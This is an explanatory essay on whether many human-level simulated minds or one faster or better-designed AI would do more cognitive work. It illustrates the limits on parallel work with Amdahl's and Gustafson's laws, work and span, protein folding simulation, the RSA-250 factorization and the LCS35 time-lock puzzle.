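# Many simulated minds or one ideal AI: the limits on doing cognitive work in parallel

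## The question: many human-level minds or one better system

If computer programs had roughly human abilities, whoever controlled a large data center could run as many of them as the hardware allowed and divide the work among them, or use all of the hardware for a single system that thinks faster or has a better design. Whether the group could match the single system depends largely on how much of the thinking can be done in parallel, with several parts of a task under way at the same time.

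A simulated mind is a program with roughly the abilities of one human. It can be an instance (one running copy) of a human-level AI model, or a brain emulation, which reproduces the information processing of a particular scanned brain closely enough to respond as that person would. Nobody has made an emulation of a human brain. A data center of minds is many simulated minds that run at once on shared hardware and can exchange messages.

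Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave the best-known description of such a place in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagines a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can work on its own for days or weeks at a time. The computers that trained it could run millions of instances, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He based this speed on the AI systems of the time, which could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps twenty. The copies could pursue unrelated tasks or collaborate as people do, perhaps with some groups specially trained for particular jobs. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he supposes that the country has a population of 50 million and can take ten cognitive actions for every one that humans can take.

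Amodei's country has more minds than a human institute, and its minds are also faster and cleverer. If it cured a disease, we could not tell from the cure alone which of these advantages had mattered. Comparing many minds with one requires separating these advantages, and the usual starting point is a classification that the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in his book *Superintelligence* (2014).

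### Bostrom's three forms

A speed superintelligence can do what a human mind can do, but much faster. Bostrom's simplest example is a brain emulation on fast hardware. *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) quotes his estimate that an emulation running at ten thousand times the speed of a biological brain could read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. The arithmetic is about right, since four hours at ten thousand times human speed equal about four and a half years of thinking without sleep. But the thesis would have to require only thought, because laboratory experiments would still run at their normal speed.

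The EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* defines the term as a system of many smaller intellects whose joint performance across many very general domains far exceeds that of any existing cognitive system. Firms, academic communities and countries are weaker collectives. According to the Lifeboat Foundation's explanation of Bostrom's idea, they can solve problems that break into parts which people can pursue in parallel and verify independently. A collective becomes stronger when it adds members or organizes them better. A data center of minds is also a collective, but not necessarily a superintelligent one, since it could consist of a thousand simulated bookkeepers.

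Quality superintelligence is the hardest of the three to define. The EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence* defines it as a system at least as fast as a typical human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent. Bostrom explains it by analogy with the difference between humans and other animals. Chimpanzees would presumably not arrive at algebra even if they had more time or there were more of them.

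In *Superintelligence 5* (2014), Katja Grace, who ran an online reading group on the book, compares the three forms to baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, and baking better cakes. She also summarizes Bostrom's distinction between direct and indirect reach. The forms differ in direct reach because each is especially good at different tasks, but they have the same indirect reach because any of them could eventually bring about the others.

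### Why speed can stand in for numbers

Grace then gives three reasons to prefer a fast system to a collective. A collective helps only if somebody can divide the task into parts that run in parallel. It generally has more communication overhead between those parts. And it cannot produce a single unit of output as quickly as a comparable fast system. She takes this to suggest that a comparable fast system can do anything a collective can, at least as well.

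The point about single units is easiest to see in human organizations. According to AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI risk, no number of people working together will program an operating system in one minute, or play great chess at one second per move. Grace's example is looking up a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner, while ten ordinary people searching separately find it only a bit sooner than one, depending on how much their search times vary. But the result depends on how the search is set up. If the fact is somewhere in ten thick volumes and each person searches a different one, ten people are nearly as fast as the sped-up person.

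A more general argument supports Grace's conclusion. Any plan by which N workers at normal speed finish a job can be cut into short intervals, say of one minute. A single worker who is N times faster can do each worker's share of the first minute's work in turn, taking one Nth of a minute for each. By the end of the minute, the fast worker has produced every result the team would have, including any messages the workers would have sent each other, and can go on to the next minute. So the fast worker finishes no later than the team, whatever the plan.

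There is no such recipe in the other direction. Suppose a job consists of a hundred one-hour steps, each of which needs the result of the one before. A worker ten times faster finishes in ten hours. Ten workers at normal speed still need a hundred hours, because only one of them can work at a time.

Computer scientists use two quantities to describe where a job falls between these cases. Its work is the total number of steps it needs. Its span is the number of steps in the longest chain in which each step must wait for the one before. If every step takes the same time, we can express both in minutes.

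Someone preparing sixty handwritten invitations spends 30 minutes drafting the text, 2 minutes copying each card (120 minutes in total), and 10 minutes checking the finished stack against the guest list. The work is 160 minutes. The span is 42 minutes, which covers the draft, one card and the check. If one person drafts, one person checks, and helpers share only the copying, the times are as follows.

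| N | N people at normal speed | One person N times faster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 160 minutes | 160 minutes |
| 4 | 70 minutes | 40 minutes |
| 10 | 52 minutes | 16 minutes |
| 60 | 42 minutes | 2 minutes 40 seconds |
| 1,000 | 42 minutes | about 10 seconds |

After the sixtieth helper, more people make no difference. The fast person keeps gaining, because speed shortens the span as well as the work.

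The span depends on the method, so another method for the same job may have a shorter one. Several people could each check part of the guest list, which would reduce the 42 minutes. Dividing up the drafting looks harder, though it may be possible.

Some steps in a chain consist of waiting for a physical process, such as cells growing in a dish, and a faster mind cannot speed those up. Amodei builds his forecast for biology around this limit. He thinks many of the major discoveries, perhaps most, are independent of each other, so a country of geniuses could work on them at once. Others have what he calls "serial dependence", where discovery A supplies the tools or knowledge for discovery B. He guesses that AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years, but he is very skeptical of fitting 100 years into one, because of serial dependence and the time experiments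 take. The numbers rest on his judgment as a former biologist. But his reasoning is about span, which limits a single fast mind as much as a million slow ones where the chain consists of experiments.

### Diversity, and what a fair comparison holds equal

Grace raises one counterexample to her conclusion. Groups often include people with different knowledge and approaches, and such a group can do much more productive thinking than one person. She decides that this is not an advantage of collectives as such, since a single fast system could take varied approaches at different times.

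That reply is stronger for fast hardware than for a fast mind. The minute-by-minute argument above assumes that the fast worker can play every part in the plan. A fast enough computer could do this by storing N different simulated minds and running each in turn for a moment. One person's mind running a thousand times faster could study a new field in an afternoon, but it would bring the same habits and blind spots to each field, and it might lose track of its work when it switched between a thousand half-finished jobs. A data center filled with identical copies of one model would also have the same blind spots in every copy. The diversity objection therefore applies only if the minds differ, as Amodei's specially trained groups might.

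Much of the disagreement over whether many minds or one would do better goes away once both have the same total computation and the same elapsed time. A million instances at ten times human speed do as much thinking per hour as ten million at human speed, so a single mind using the same computation would run at ten million times human speed. (Whether any hardware could run such a mind is a separate question.) Comparing the instances with a mind at only a million times human speed would favor the instances. Elapsed time has to match because speed gives no advantage without a deadline, since a mind at normal speed eventually finishes everything a faster copy could.

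Memory and knowledge are easier to overlook. N minds have N working memories and N sets of notes, so one fast mind with a single person's storage starts at a disadvantage unrelated to parallelism. Likewise, a hundred specialists may beat one fast generalist because they have read more. A fair test gives both sides access to the same knowledge or counts the generalist's learning time against the deadline.

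Bostrom's indirect reach also complicates the comparison, because the minds in a data center could design a better AI, then shut themselves down and give it their hardware. Any later achievements would be the new system's. A comparison should either exclude this route or count the design time as part of the time the minds took.

### Three different rivals

The simplest version of "one better system" is a single simulated mind that runs N times faster than each of the N minds it competes with.

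Another is an integrated system that runs on the same parallel hardware as the many minds, at the same pace, but wastes less of it. Simulated humans who cooperate have to put their thoughts into messages, read each other's messages and wait for replies, and each has a full set of human abilities, most of which are idle at any moment. An integrated system could keep one shared memory and use its computation for the task.

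The remaining rival has better thoughts, so it sees a solution the others would miss or finds a method that takes far less work. The ideal single AI is the best-designed single system that the same hardware could run, and it may combine all three advantages in whatever mix works best.

An argument against one of these rivals may not apply to the others. Sandberg (2018) describes physical, logical and technical limits to computation, so there is some limit to how fast a machine can run a human mind. Suppose that limit were proved to be a thousand times the speed of a brain. This would rule out the fast single mind as a rival to a million minds, but an integrated system might still be one, because its components need be no faster than those the million minds use.

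If simulated minds turn out to cooperate with almost no overhead, perhaps because copies of one model can predict how the others will interpret a message, the integrated system would lose most of its advantage in communication. The fast single mind would still do better on any job that consists of one long chain of dependent steps.

The data center matches the fast single mind on a job that splits perfectly, such as checking a million unrelated translations, because the span is tiny compared with the work. An integrated system might still do the checking with a fraction of the hardware, because checking a translation does not require everything a human mind can do.

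People also disagree about whether a larger number of minds can make up for lower quality. AISafety.info says that ten thousand average physicists trying to invent general relativity for the first time would probably fail where Einstein succeeded. This is an intuition that nobody can test by rerunning history. A commenter under the article sees no reason why a sufficiently clever organization of human-level minds could not emulate a greater one. The commenter is right in principle, because a person with pencil and paper can carry out the steps of any computer program, and so can a crowd passing slips of paper around. Given enough time, the crowd could therefore work out anything a better program could compute.

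However, a data center that simulated people who simulated a better mind by hand would spend nearly all of its computation on the people. A person needs seconds for an arithmetic operation that a processor completes in about a billionth of a second. With the same hardware and deadline, the simulated people would need a far more efficient way to organize themselves, and the commenter does not describe one.

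## How much faster a divided task can finish

Choosing between many minds and one better mind resembles a choice computer designers faced in the 1960s, when they could either connect several processors or build a faster one. The computer architect Gene Amdahl argued for the faster processor in 1967, because every program has some steps that only one processor can work on while the others sit idle.

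### Amdahl's law

Suppose one worker needs 100 hours for a task, and 5 of those hours go to steps that can't be divided among workers. Ten workers split the other 95 hours, so they finish in 5 + 9.5 = 14.5 hours. Their speed-up is the time one worker takes divided by the time the group takes, which is 100/14.5, or about 6.9.

The general formula comes from doing the same with letters. Let T be the time that one worker needs, and let s be the serial fraction, the share of that time which workers cannot divide among themselves. N workers need sT for the serial part and (1 − s)T/N for the rest. Dividing T by the sum of the two gives Amdahl's law:

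S = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

As N grows, (1 − s)/N approaches zero and S approaches 1/s. A serial fraction of 5% therefore caps the speed-up at 1/0.05 = 20. Nineteen workers already reach a speed-up of 10, so adding more can at most double it. A hundred workers reach 16.8 and a thousand reach 19.6. A thousand minds at normal speed would therefore finish this task about as soon as one mind at 20 times normal speed, while one mind at 1,000 times normal speed would finish it in a thousandth of the time.

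Amdahl's law does not specify the size of s, the serial fraction. According to *Scalability in Computing and Robotics* (2020), Amdahl's 1967 paper did not contain the equation, which came later. But Amdahl did estimate s in that paper, as Wolfe recounts in *Compilers and More* (2015). He thought that about 40% of the instructions in programs of his time were housekeeping that had to run in sequence. He believed programmers might halve this share but would probably never cut it to a third of its size, and concluded that the speed-up would stay between fivefold and sevenfold. Wolfe, a compiler engineer, considers the estimate much too conservative, since programmers have learned to write highly parallel programs and get far larger speed-ups. This is a reason to be careful with confident guesses about the serial fraction of research or engineering. People can measure s for the way they do a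 task now, but they may later find a way with a smaller s.

The law also applies to a single worker who gets faster at only part of a job. Hill and Marty (2017), in *Retrospective on Amdahl's Law in the Multicore Era*, give the example of a program that spends 75% of its time in one function. Making that function infinitely fast would make the whole program only four times faster. Likewise, if a quarter of the time in a biology project is spent waiting for cells to grow, faster thinking can make the project at most four times faster.

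A system can also combine the two approaches. Wolfe considers a machine with one powerful processor for the serial steps and many weaker ones for everything else. If a mind at ten times normal speed did the serial 5%, that part would take 0.5% of the original time, and the cap would rise from 20 to 200. With 1,000 ordinary minds on the rest, the speed-up would be about 168 instead of 19.6. Hill and Marty point out that many Intel processors similarly raise the speed of one core (a processor within the chip) while the other cores are idle. A data center could likewise use its idle hardware to speed up the one mind that the others are waiting for, provided that extra hardware can make a mind faster.

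### Gustafson's reply

John Gustafson, another computer scientist, replied in 1988 that people with more processors often want to do a bigger job rather than finish the same job sooner. Wolfe's example is the daily weather forecast, which has to be ready within two to four hours. When forecasters get a faster computer, they compute a more precise forecast in the same time.

Gustafson's formula starts from the group. Suppose N workers finish a job in one hour, and for a fraction s of that hour only one of them can work. A single worker would need s hours for the serial part and N(1 − s) hours for the rest. The speed-up is therefore

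S = s + (1 − s)N

The speed-up has no fixed cap when the task grows with the number of processors. Wolfe gives the example of a problem that is 90% parallel. Amdahl's law limits its speed-up to 10, however many processors work on it. But if the parallel part grows 1,000 times larger and the serial part stays the same size, 1,000 processors can reach a speed-up of about 900.

The two formulas are consistent, but they measure s on different jobs. In the enlarged job, one worker would spend 0.1 hours on the serial part and 900 hours on the rest, so the serial fraction in Amdahl's sense has fallen from 10% to about 0.01%. Putting that fraction into Amdahl's law also gives a speed-up of 900. Gustafson's result depends on the serial part staying the same size as the job grows, or growing too slowly to matter much. Wolfe says this is true often enough to make highly parallel computers useful.

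Amdahl's law applies to a single urgent problem. If doctors need to identify an unknown pathogen by Friday, a data center's capacity to study a thousand pathogens in the same week does not help them. Gustafson's formula fits an institution with a stream of problems, or with one problem that becomes more valuable to solve as it gets bigger. For a stream of problems, the institution gets more answers, though each arrives no sooner than before. But if later problems need the results of earlier ones, the stream is one long task and Amdahl's limit applies again.

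When a job can grow this way, the data center is almost as fast as the fast single mind. In Wolfe's example, 1,000 workers finish the enlarged job in an hour, while one worker 1,000 times faster would need 54 minutes.

Splitting a search between two people makes it only twice as fast on average, though in some searches the group can seem to do better than that. Wolfe describes two people looking for a number in a telephone book, one starting at the front and the other in the middle. If the number is the first entry of the second half, the second person finds it at once, while someone working alone from the front would have to read half the book. A single reader at double speed could find it just as quickly by alternating between the two halves.

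In the other case, each added processor brings its own cache, a small and very fast memory, so a job too large for one cache may fit into several. N processors can then finish the job more than N times as fast as one. A fair comparison of many minds with one has to remove this memory advantage.

### Work and span

Amdahl's law assumes that a task consists of a part that can't be shared at all and a part that can be shared perfectly among any number of minds. Real tasks rarely divide this way. While one mind follows a long chain of dependent steps, others may be able to work on other steps whose results the chain will need later. Work and span describe such tasks better because they allow for any pattern of dependence between steps.

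Let W be the work and D the span, and suppose for simplicity that every step takes an hour. N minds need at least D hours, because the steps in the longest chain must be done one after another. They also need at least W/N hours, because together they complete at most N steps an hour. The time also has an upper limit, as long as no mind stays idle while there is a step it could start.

Consider the hours in which at least one mind is idle. By the rule, every available step is already under way, so each such hour takes one step off the longest remaining chain. There can be at most D of these hours. If there are D of them, they account for at least D steps, since somebody is working in each. At most W − D steps are left for the hours in which all N minds are busy, and these go by at N steps an hour. (With fewer idle hours, the total comes out lower.) The time is therefore at most

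D + (W − D)/N

Computer scientists call this Brent's bound. The four people preparing invitations had 160 minutes of work with a span of 42 minutes, so by the formula they would need at most 71.5 minutes, and they took 70.

A project with 10,000 hours of work and a 500-hour span would take a thousand minds between 500 and 509.5 hours (500 + 9,500/1,000), or about three weeks. One mind running at 1,000 times normal speed would finish in 10 hours. Using a million minds instead of a thousand would save at most 9.5 hours.

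Five minds, by contrast, need between 2,000 and 2,400 hours, while one mind at five times normal speed needs 2,000. In general, N minds take at most 1 + (N − 1)D/W times as long as one mind at N times normal speed. A project can therefore make good use of roughly W/D minds, which is 20 here. A group much smaller than that finishes almost as soon as the equivalent fast mind. In a much larger group, most members aren't needed, although they could work on something else.

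The order in which the work can be done matters most when N is close to this ratio. Twenty minds could need anywhere from 500 to 975 hours. They need 975 if the 500-hour chain must be finished before anyone can start the other 9,500 hours of work, because nineteen minds then wait about three weeks. They could finish in 500 if there is always enough other work to do alongside the chain. Amdahl's law with s = 500/10,000 gives 975 hours because it assumes that nobody else can work during the serial part.

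The rule works even when no one knows the whole plan in advance, as in research, where people discover the next steps as they go. It does require that minds find out immediately which steps are ready and that passing on a result takes no time. A cleverer method may shorten the chain, though computer scientists suspect that for some problems no method can shorten it much.

### When workers also have to coordinate

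So far, an extra worker has been at worst useless. But anyone who has worked in a growing team knows that an extra colleague can slow the others down. Neil Gunther, who works on computer performance, proposed a formula that includes this effect. In the version that Gunther (2008), in *A General Theory of Computational Scalability Based on Rational Functions*, gives, the output of N workers compared with one worker is

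N / (1 + a(N − 1) + bN(N − 1))

The term with a represents queuing: workers wait for a resource that can serve only one of them at a time. If b is zero, the formula is equivalent to Amdahl's law, with a as the serial fraction. The term with b represents the work of keeping everyone consistent. N workers form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so if every pair has to exchange information, this work grows roughly with the square of the number of workers.

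In Gunther's examples from computing, searching a text in parallel or reading from a database that nobody changes causes almost no delay of either kind. Online reservation systems and programs that update shared records have both kinds, because each change affects what other processes may do next. Similarly, a thousand minds reading in the same library would delay each other far less than a thousand minds editing the same chapter.

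Output peaks at N = √((1 − a)/b). With a = 0.05 and b = 0.0001, this is √9,500, or about 97 workers. The table compares the result with Amdahl's law at the same serial fraction.

| N | Speed-up by Amdahl's law | Speed-up by Gunther's formula |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| 50 | 14.5 | 13.5 |
| 97 | 16.7 | 14.4 |
| 200 | 18.3 | 13.4 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 6.6 |
| 10,000 | 20.0 | 0.95 |

Up to about 50 workers, b barely affects the results. But 1,000 workers produce less than half as much as 97, and 10,000 are slightly slower than one. Gunther compares this decline to Brooks's law, the software engineering rule of thumb that adding people to a late project makes it later.

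With these values, a sensible manager would put 97 minds on the task and give the rest something else to do, so communication limits the useful size of a team. Making the best team ten times larger requires cutting the communication overhead b by a factor of 100, because the best team size is inversely proportional to the square root of b. The larger team would achieve a speed-up of only about 19, compared with 14.4, because the serial 5% still caps it at 20.

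These values of a and b are only illustrative. In practice, engineers measure a system's output at several sizes and choose the values that fit best. Gunther calls his formula universal and argues that it covers all practical cases, but the proof concerns one family of formulas and a model in which machines queue for a single repairman. It does not show that every group of minds must have overhead for every pair of members. A company of 10,000 people avoids most of that overhead by having people talk mainly to their own team, though information then passes through more people. Measuring the overhead for AI agents that work together requires experiments.

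### Short and long simulations of proteins

Biologists use computers to simulate how proteins, which are long molecules, fold into particular shapes. The program calculates the forces between all the atoms, moves each atom slightly, and repeats. Each step covers about two femtoseconds, or two millionths of a billionth of a second, and starts from the positions calculated in the previous step. Simulating one millisecond therefore takes about 500 billion steps, which must be done in order.

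Folding@home, which began in October 2000, distributes such simulations to volunteers' computers. *Folding@Home and Genome@Home* (2009), the project's own account, puts the speed of a processor at about one nanosecond of simulated time a day. More than 40,000 participants contributed 10,000 years of processor time in about 12 months, enough at that speed to simulate about 3.65 milliseconds. One processor working for the whole year would have simulated only 365 nanoseconds, and would have needed about 2,700 years to reach a millisecond. Processors have since become faster. *A Trust-Based Approach for Volunteer-Based Distributed Computing* (2021) gives about 20 nanoseconds a day for a single core, but at that speed a millisecond would still take about 137 years.

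The volunteers could not simply share a single long run. Different processors can calculate the forces on different groups of atoms within one step, but they have to exchange the new positions before any of them can start the next. If each exchange over the internet takes 20 milliseconds, 500 billion exchanges take more than 300 years, even if the calculations take no time.

Folding takes between milliseconds and seconds, and a single machine has simulated a protein for long enough to reach the lower end of that range. *A Trust-Based Approach* concludes that no single computer or cluster can simulate folding, which is too strong at that end. Anton, a special-purpose supercomputer from the private laboratory D. E. Shaw Research, divides each step among hundreds of custom chips connected by very fast links. In 2010 David Shaw and colleagues reported a continuous run of one millisecond for BPTI,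 a small protein. To cover a millisecond in a hundred days, a machine has to complete each step, including all communication, in about 17 microseconds. Anton's parallel hardware works as one fast simulator, whereas Folding@home runs many slow simulators separately.

The simplest way to study an event that takes much longer than a few hundred nanoseconds, using runs of only that length, is to do many runs and rely on chance. Some small proteins stay unfolded for a long time and then fold rather suddenly. If the average wait is 10 microseconds, about one in a hundred runs of 100 nanoseconds will include the event, so ten thousand runs should produce roughly a hundred examples. This only works if the folding, once it starts, fits into 100 nanoseconds. A protein that first has to pass through several intermediate shapes will almost never finish in time.

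For such proteins, researchers join the short runs together with a statistical model called a Markov state model. They first sort the shapes from all the runs into groups, or states. Then they choose an interval, say 50 nanoseconds, and count how often a protein in one state is in each of the others an interval later. These frequencies form a table of probabilities. Researchers can apply the table repeatedly to predict what happens over far longer times than any single run.

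In an invented example, a protein can be in one of three states, unfolded, intermediate or folded. In each 50-nanosecond interval, an unfolded protein has a 0.1% chance of reaching the intermediate state. From there it has a 1% chance of folding and a 1% chance of unfolding again. It takes an average of 1,000 intervals to reach the intermediate state and another 50 to leave it. Half the time it leaves by unfolding and has to start over, so it needs two attempts on average. The average folding time is therefore 2 × 1,050 = 2,100 intervals, or 105 microseconds. This calculation doesn't require any single run to show a protein going all the way from unfolded to folded.

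The method greatly shortens the time needed but doesn't much reduce the total computing, which is still large. To see the first transition about a hundred times, researchers would need 100,000 runs of 50 nanoseconds each, or five milliseconds of simulation in total. If each processor simulates one nanosecond a day, 100,000 processors could finish in 50 days, while a single processor would need 288 years on average to see one protein fold.

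The model contains only states that at least one run visited, so it may leave out a rare shape or an unusual route to the folded state. Researchers can start new runs from newly discovered shapes, but then each round has to wait for the results of the previous one, and the span grows again.

The model also treats all proteins in one state alike, whatever they were doing before. If a state consists of two groups of shapes with a barrier between them, a protein that has just entered will behave differently from one that has been there for some time. The predicted changes then tend to be too fast. A longer interval reduces this error, because a protein's next state then depends less on where it came from, but it requires longer runs.

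A single long run has no such joins and shows the actual order of events, but it is only one history. If folding takes 100 microseconds on average, a one-millisecond run contains at most about ten examples, which give only a rough estimate. Neither approach helps if the formula for the forces is wrong.

### Factoring RSA-250

RSA-250 is a 250-digit number from a public list of challenges, the product of two secret primes of 125 digits each. The RSA encryption system relies on the difficulty of recovering such primes to protect messages. A French-American team announced the two primes on 28 February 2020. *Factorization of RSA-250* (Boudot, Gaudry and colleagues, 2020) puts the total computation at about 2,700 core-years, where a core-year is one processor core working for a year. RSA-250 was the largest challenge number of its type to be factored until September 2026, when the engineer Eric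 Lu published a factor of RSA-260. Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* quotes a member of the RSA-250 team as expecting the larger number to take about three times as much computation.

The method, called the number field sieve, has two stages that take a lot of computation. A much simpler method shows the idea behind them. To factor 1,649, it squares some numbers slightly above the square root of 1,649 and keeps the remainders after division by 1,649. The square of 41 leaves 32, and the square of 43 leaves 200. Neither remainder is a square, but their product, 6,400, is the square of 80. The product of 41 and 43 leaves a remainder of 114, so 114² and 80² leave the same remainder, and 1,649 divides their difference, (114 − 80)(114 + 80). The first factor, 114 − 80, is 34. The largest number that divides both 34 and 1,649 is 17, which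 gives 1,649 = 17 × 97.

Two people could have tried 41 and 43 without any contact. But someone would have needed both results, 32 and 200, to notice that their product is a square. Factoring RSA-250 involved the same two kinds of work, with billions of candidates.

The team spent 2,450 core-years on sieving, the search for useful candidates. Boudot, Gaudry and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing the difficulty of factorization and discrete logarithm*, explain that the search splits into jobs that never need to communicate. A central server handed out the jobs, collected the results and reissued any job that failed. The team could therefore use different types of computers in different countries, including machines where higher-priority users could stop the jobs at any moment. According to UC San Diego, the project used tens of thousands of machines around the world. The search produced 8.7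 billion candidates, about 6.1 billion of them unique.

The other 250 core-years went to linear algebra, the stage that finds which candidates to combine. After some preparation, the candidates formed a table with about 405 million rows and 100 billion nonzero entries. The program has to multiply this table by a list of numbers, then multiply the table by the result, and repeat this more than a million times. A table this large does not fit in one machine's memory, so several machines have to hold parts of it and exchange results at every step.

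Boudot and colleagues describe this stage in more detail for RSA-240, a slightly smaller number that they factored with the same software. They ran four separate chains of multiplications, each on eight computers with fast connections. Each multiplication took 1.3 seconds, about 30% of which was communication. The size of the table implies about 1.65 million multiplications per chain, or 25 days of uninterrupted computing. The work took 37 days because other people were also using the cluster. Adding computers to a chain made each multiplication faster, but by less and less, because communication took a growing share of the time.

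Linear algebra made up about 9% of the core-years for RSA-250, but core-years measure work, and hundreds of cores shared this work. If it had been serial, it would have capped the speed-up at 11. For RSA-240, the long multiplications in the linear algebra took 69 core-years and finished in 37 days, so about 680 cores were busy on average. Unlike in the other stages, the machines doing linear algebra have to wait for each other every second or so. Tens of thousands of separate machines around the world could not have synchronized that often.

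The team could also shorten the chains by running more of them at once. The chains do not need to communicate with each other, but combining their results at the end takes more computation when there are more of them. For RSA-250 the team doubled the number of chains to eight, and each needed only about 1.2 million multiplications, even though the table was larger than for RSA-240.

A team can also shift work between the two stages. A more selective search produces a smaller table, which reduces the linear algebra. Boudot and colleagues say that record attempts generally shift the balance this way, because linear algebra needs better connections and storage than sieving does. The teams do more work in total, but less of it requires constant communication. Minds in a data center could make the same trade, for instance by each working out a common result instead of waiting for a colleague to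 send it.

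## Problems with no known parallel shortcut

The team that factored RSA-250 could shorten its longest chain of steps by organizing the work differently. Complexity theorists, who classify computational problems by the resources they need, study whether some problems have a long chain under every method.

### P, NC and the circuit value problem

Complexity theorists classify problems by how the number of steps needed to solve them grows with the length of the input, n. A problem is in the class P if one processor can solve it in at most a fixed power of n steps, such as n² or n³. It is in the class NC if many processors together can solve it in at most a fixed power of log n steps, with the number of processors growing no faster than a fixed power of n. The logarithm, log n, is roughly the number of times n can be halved before reaching 1, so it is about 20 for a million items and 30 for a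 billion. A method that takes (log n)² steps therefore needs about 400 steps for a million items and 900 for a billion.

Every problem in NC is also in P, because a single processor can carry out every processor's steps in turn. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in P are outside NC and are inherently serial, meaning that no feasible number of processors can solve them in far fewer successive steps, but nobody has proved this. According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026), it is not even known whether circuits with a fixed number of layers could solve everything in P.

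The main evidence for the belief comes from P-complete problems. A problem is P-complete if it is in P and a fast parallel method can translate every other problem in P into it. A fast parallel method for solving one P-complete problem would therefore give fast parallel methods for all of P, and decades of research have not produced one.

The standard example is the circuit value problem, which is to work out a circuit's output from a diagram of its logic gates and a list of inputs, each 0 or 1. An AND gate gives 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate gives 1 if at least one is, and a NOT gate reverses its input. Each gate is easy to evaluate, and helpers can evaluate all the gates on one level at the same time, but they need the results of one level before they can start the next.

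Richard Ladner showed in 1975 that the circuit value problem, which is to work out a circuit's output from its inputs, is P-complete. His proof represents the run of a program as a circuit, with one band of gates for each time step. Each band computes the contents of the computer's memory from what they were a step earlier, and the last band gives the program's answer. Anyone who could evaluate deep circuits quickly in parallel could therefore speed up every efficient program.

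P-complete problems can still allow large parallel speed-ups. If a circuit has a million gates in 1,000 levels of 1,000, a thousand processors can evaluate it a thousand times faster than one. But it seems that no general method could reduce the 1,000 levels to a few dozen or a few hundred rounds, and keep making similar reductions as circuits get deeper.

### Combining steps in pairs

Some tasks look serial but can be done in parallel. Children add long numbers from right to left because each column may pass a carry to the next. But a helper can work out how a column will respond to a carry before knowing whether one is coming. If the column's two digits add up to 10 or more, it always passes on a carry, and if they add up to 8 or less, it never does. If they add up to 9, it passes on a carry only when it receives one.

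In 4,738 + 1,264, the columns from right to left are "always" (8 + 4), "copy" (3 + 6), "copy" (7 + 2) and "never" (4 + 1). Any two neighboring columns act like a single column of one of these three types. For example, "always" followed by "copy" makes "always", and "copy" followed by "never" makes "never". Helpers can therefore merge columns into pairs, pairs into fours, and so on. For a pair of million-digit numbers, merging takes 20 rounds and working back to each column's carry takes about 20 more, compared with a million steps when adding one column at a time.

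The same trick works for any process with only a few possible states. Suppose someone shuffles five cups a thousand times and writes down every move. One person could find the final order by following the list from the top. But a helper can combine moves 501 and 502 without knowing where any cup is. If the first takes the cup in position 2 to position 5, and the second takes the cup in position 5 to position 1, the combined move takes the cup in position 2 to position 1. Five hundred helpers, each combining one pair, reduce the thousand moves to 500. The next round leaves 250, and after ten rounds a single move is left.

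A combined step is in effect a table that lists, for every state the process could start in, the state it will end in. For the cups, five entries are enough. If the state consists of 100 yes-or-no values, a complete table has 2¹⁰⁰ rows, or about 10³⁰. Whoever has the second half of such a job can't prepare for every way the first half might end, so they have to wait for it to finish.

The method can still work when the state is large. A bank balance can be any amount, but "multiply by 1.02 and add 500" followed by "multiply by 1.03 and subtract 200" is the same as "multiply by 1.0506 and add 315". Helpers can merge a thousand such steps as easily as they merge cup moves. The method works when a combined step has a description that is short and quick to apply.

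### A puzzle meant to take 35 years

Repeated squaring shows why the description must also be quick to apply. Suppose we square 2, keep the remainder after dividing by some large number n, square that remainder, and so on. Doing this t times gives the same result as raising 2 to the power 2ᵗ and keeping the remainder, which is a very short description of the whole process. But if t is 80 trillion, the exponent has about 80 trillion binary digits, and the standard way to compute a power uses one squaring per digit, so applying the short description takes the same long chain of squarings.

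The cryptographers Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner used this idea to build time-lock puzzles, which were meant to keep a message unreadable until a certain time, however many computers people used. In 1999 Rivest published one, LCS35, for the 35th anniversary of MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science. He chose enough squarings to take about 35 years, allowing for faster chips. The cryptology blogger Schmeh (2019) explains that there is no known way to share the squarings among processors.

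Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught Belgian programmer, solved the puzzle in April 2019. MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT's 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle* puts the chain at roughly 80 trillion squarings and reports that he finished 15 years earlier than MIT had expected. His software ran for three years and three months, according to slides from MIT CSAIL. A team called Cryptophage finished in May 2019 after two months of computation on FPGAs, chips that users can configure for a single task. These times imply about 780,000 squarings a second for Fabrot and 15 million for Cryptophage.

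Cryptophage could not do two successive squarings at once either. But squaring a 616-digit number, the length of n, takes many small multiplications and additions, and special hardware can do many of these at once. As with the protein simulator Anton, the parallel hardware worked as one fast machine. Rivest has since issued a new puzzle, which should take at least another 15 years to solve, according to MIT CSAIL's *Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle, and Time Capsule of Innovations*.

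Rivest could find the answer to his own puzzle without 35 years of computing because he knew the two primes whose product is n. For example, when n is 1,649, which is 17 × 97, repeated squaring from 2 gives the remainders 4, 16, 256, 1,225, 35, 1,225, and so on. By a theorem of Euler's, someone who knows the factors can replace any exponent with its remainder after division by 16 × 96 = 1,536. After a trillion squarings, the exponent is 2 to the power of a trillion, which leaves a remainder of 1,024. Since 1,024 is 2¹⁰, a trillion squarings give the same result as ten, which is 1,225. Finding the remainder of the exponent takes about 40 short steps.

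With a number as small as 1,649, anyone could also notice that the results soon alternate between 1,225 and 35. The sequence takes far too long to repeat when the number has 616 digits, as in LCS35, but the shortcut through the factors works just as well and replaces 80 trillion squarings with roughly two thousand.

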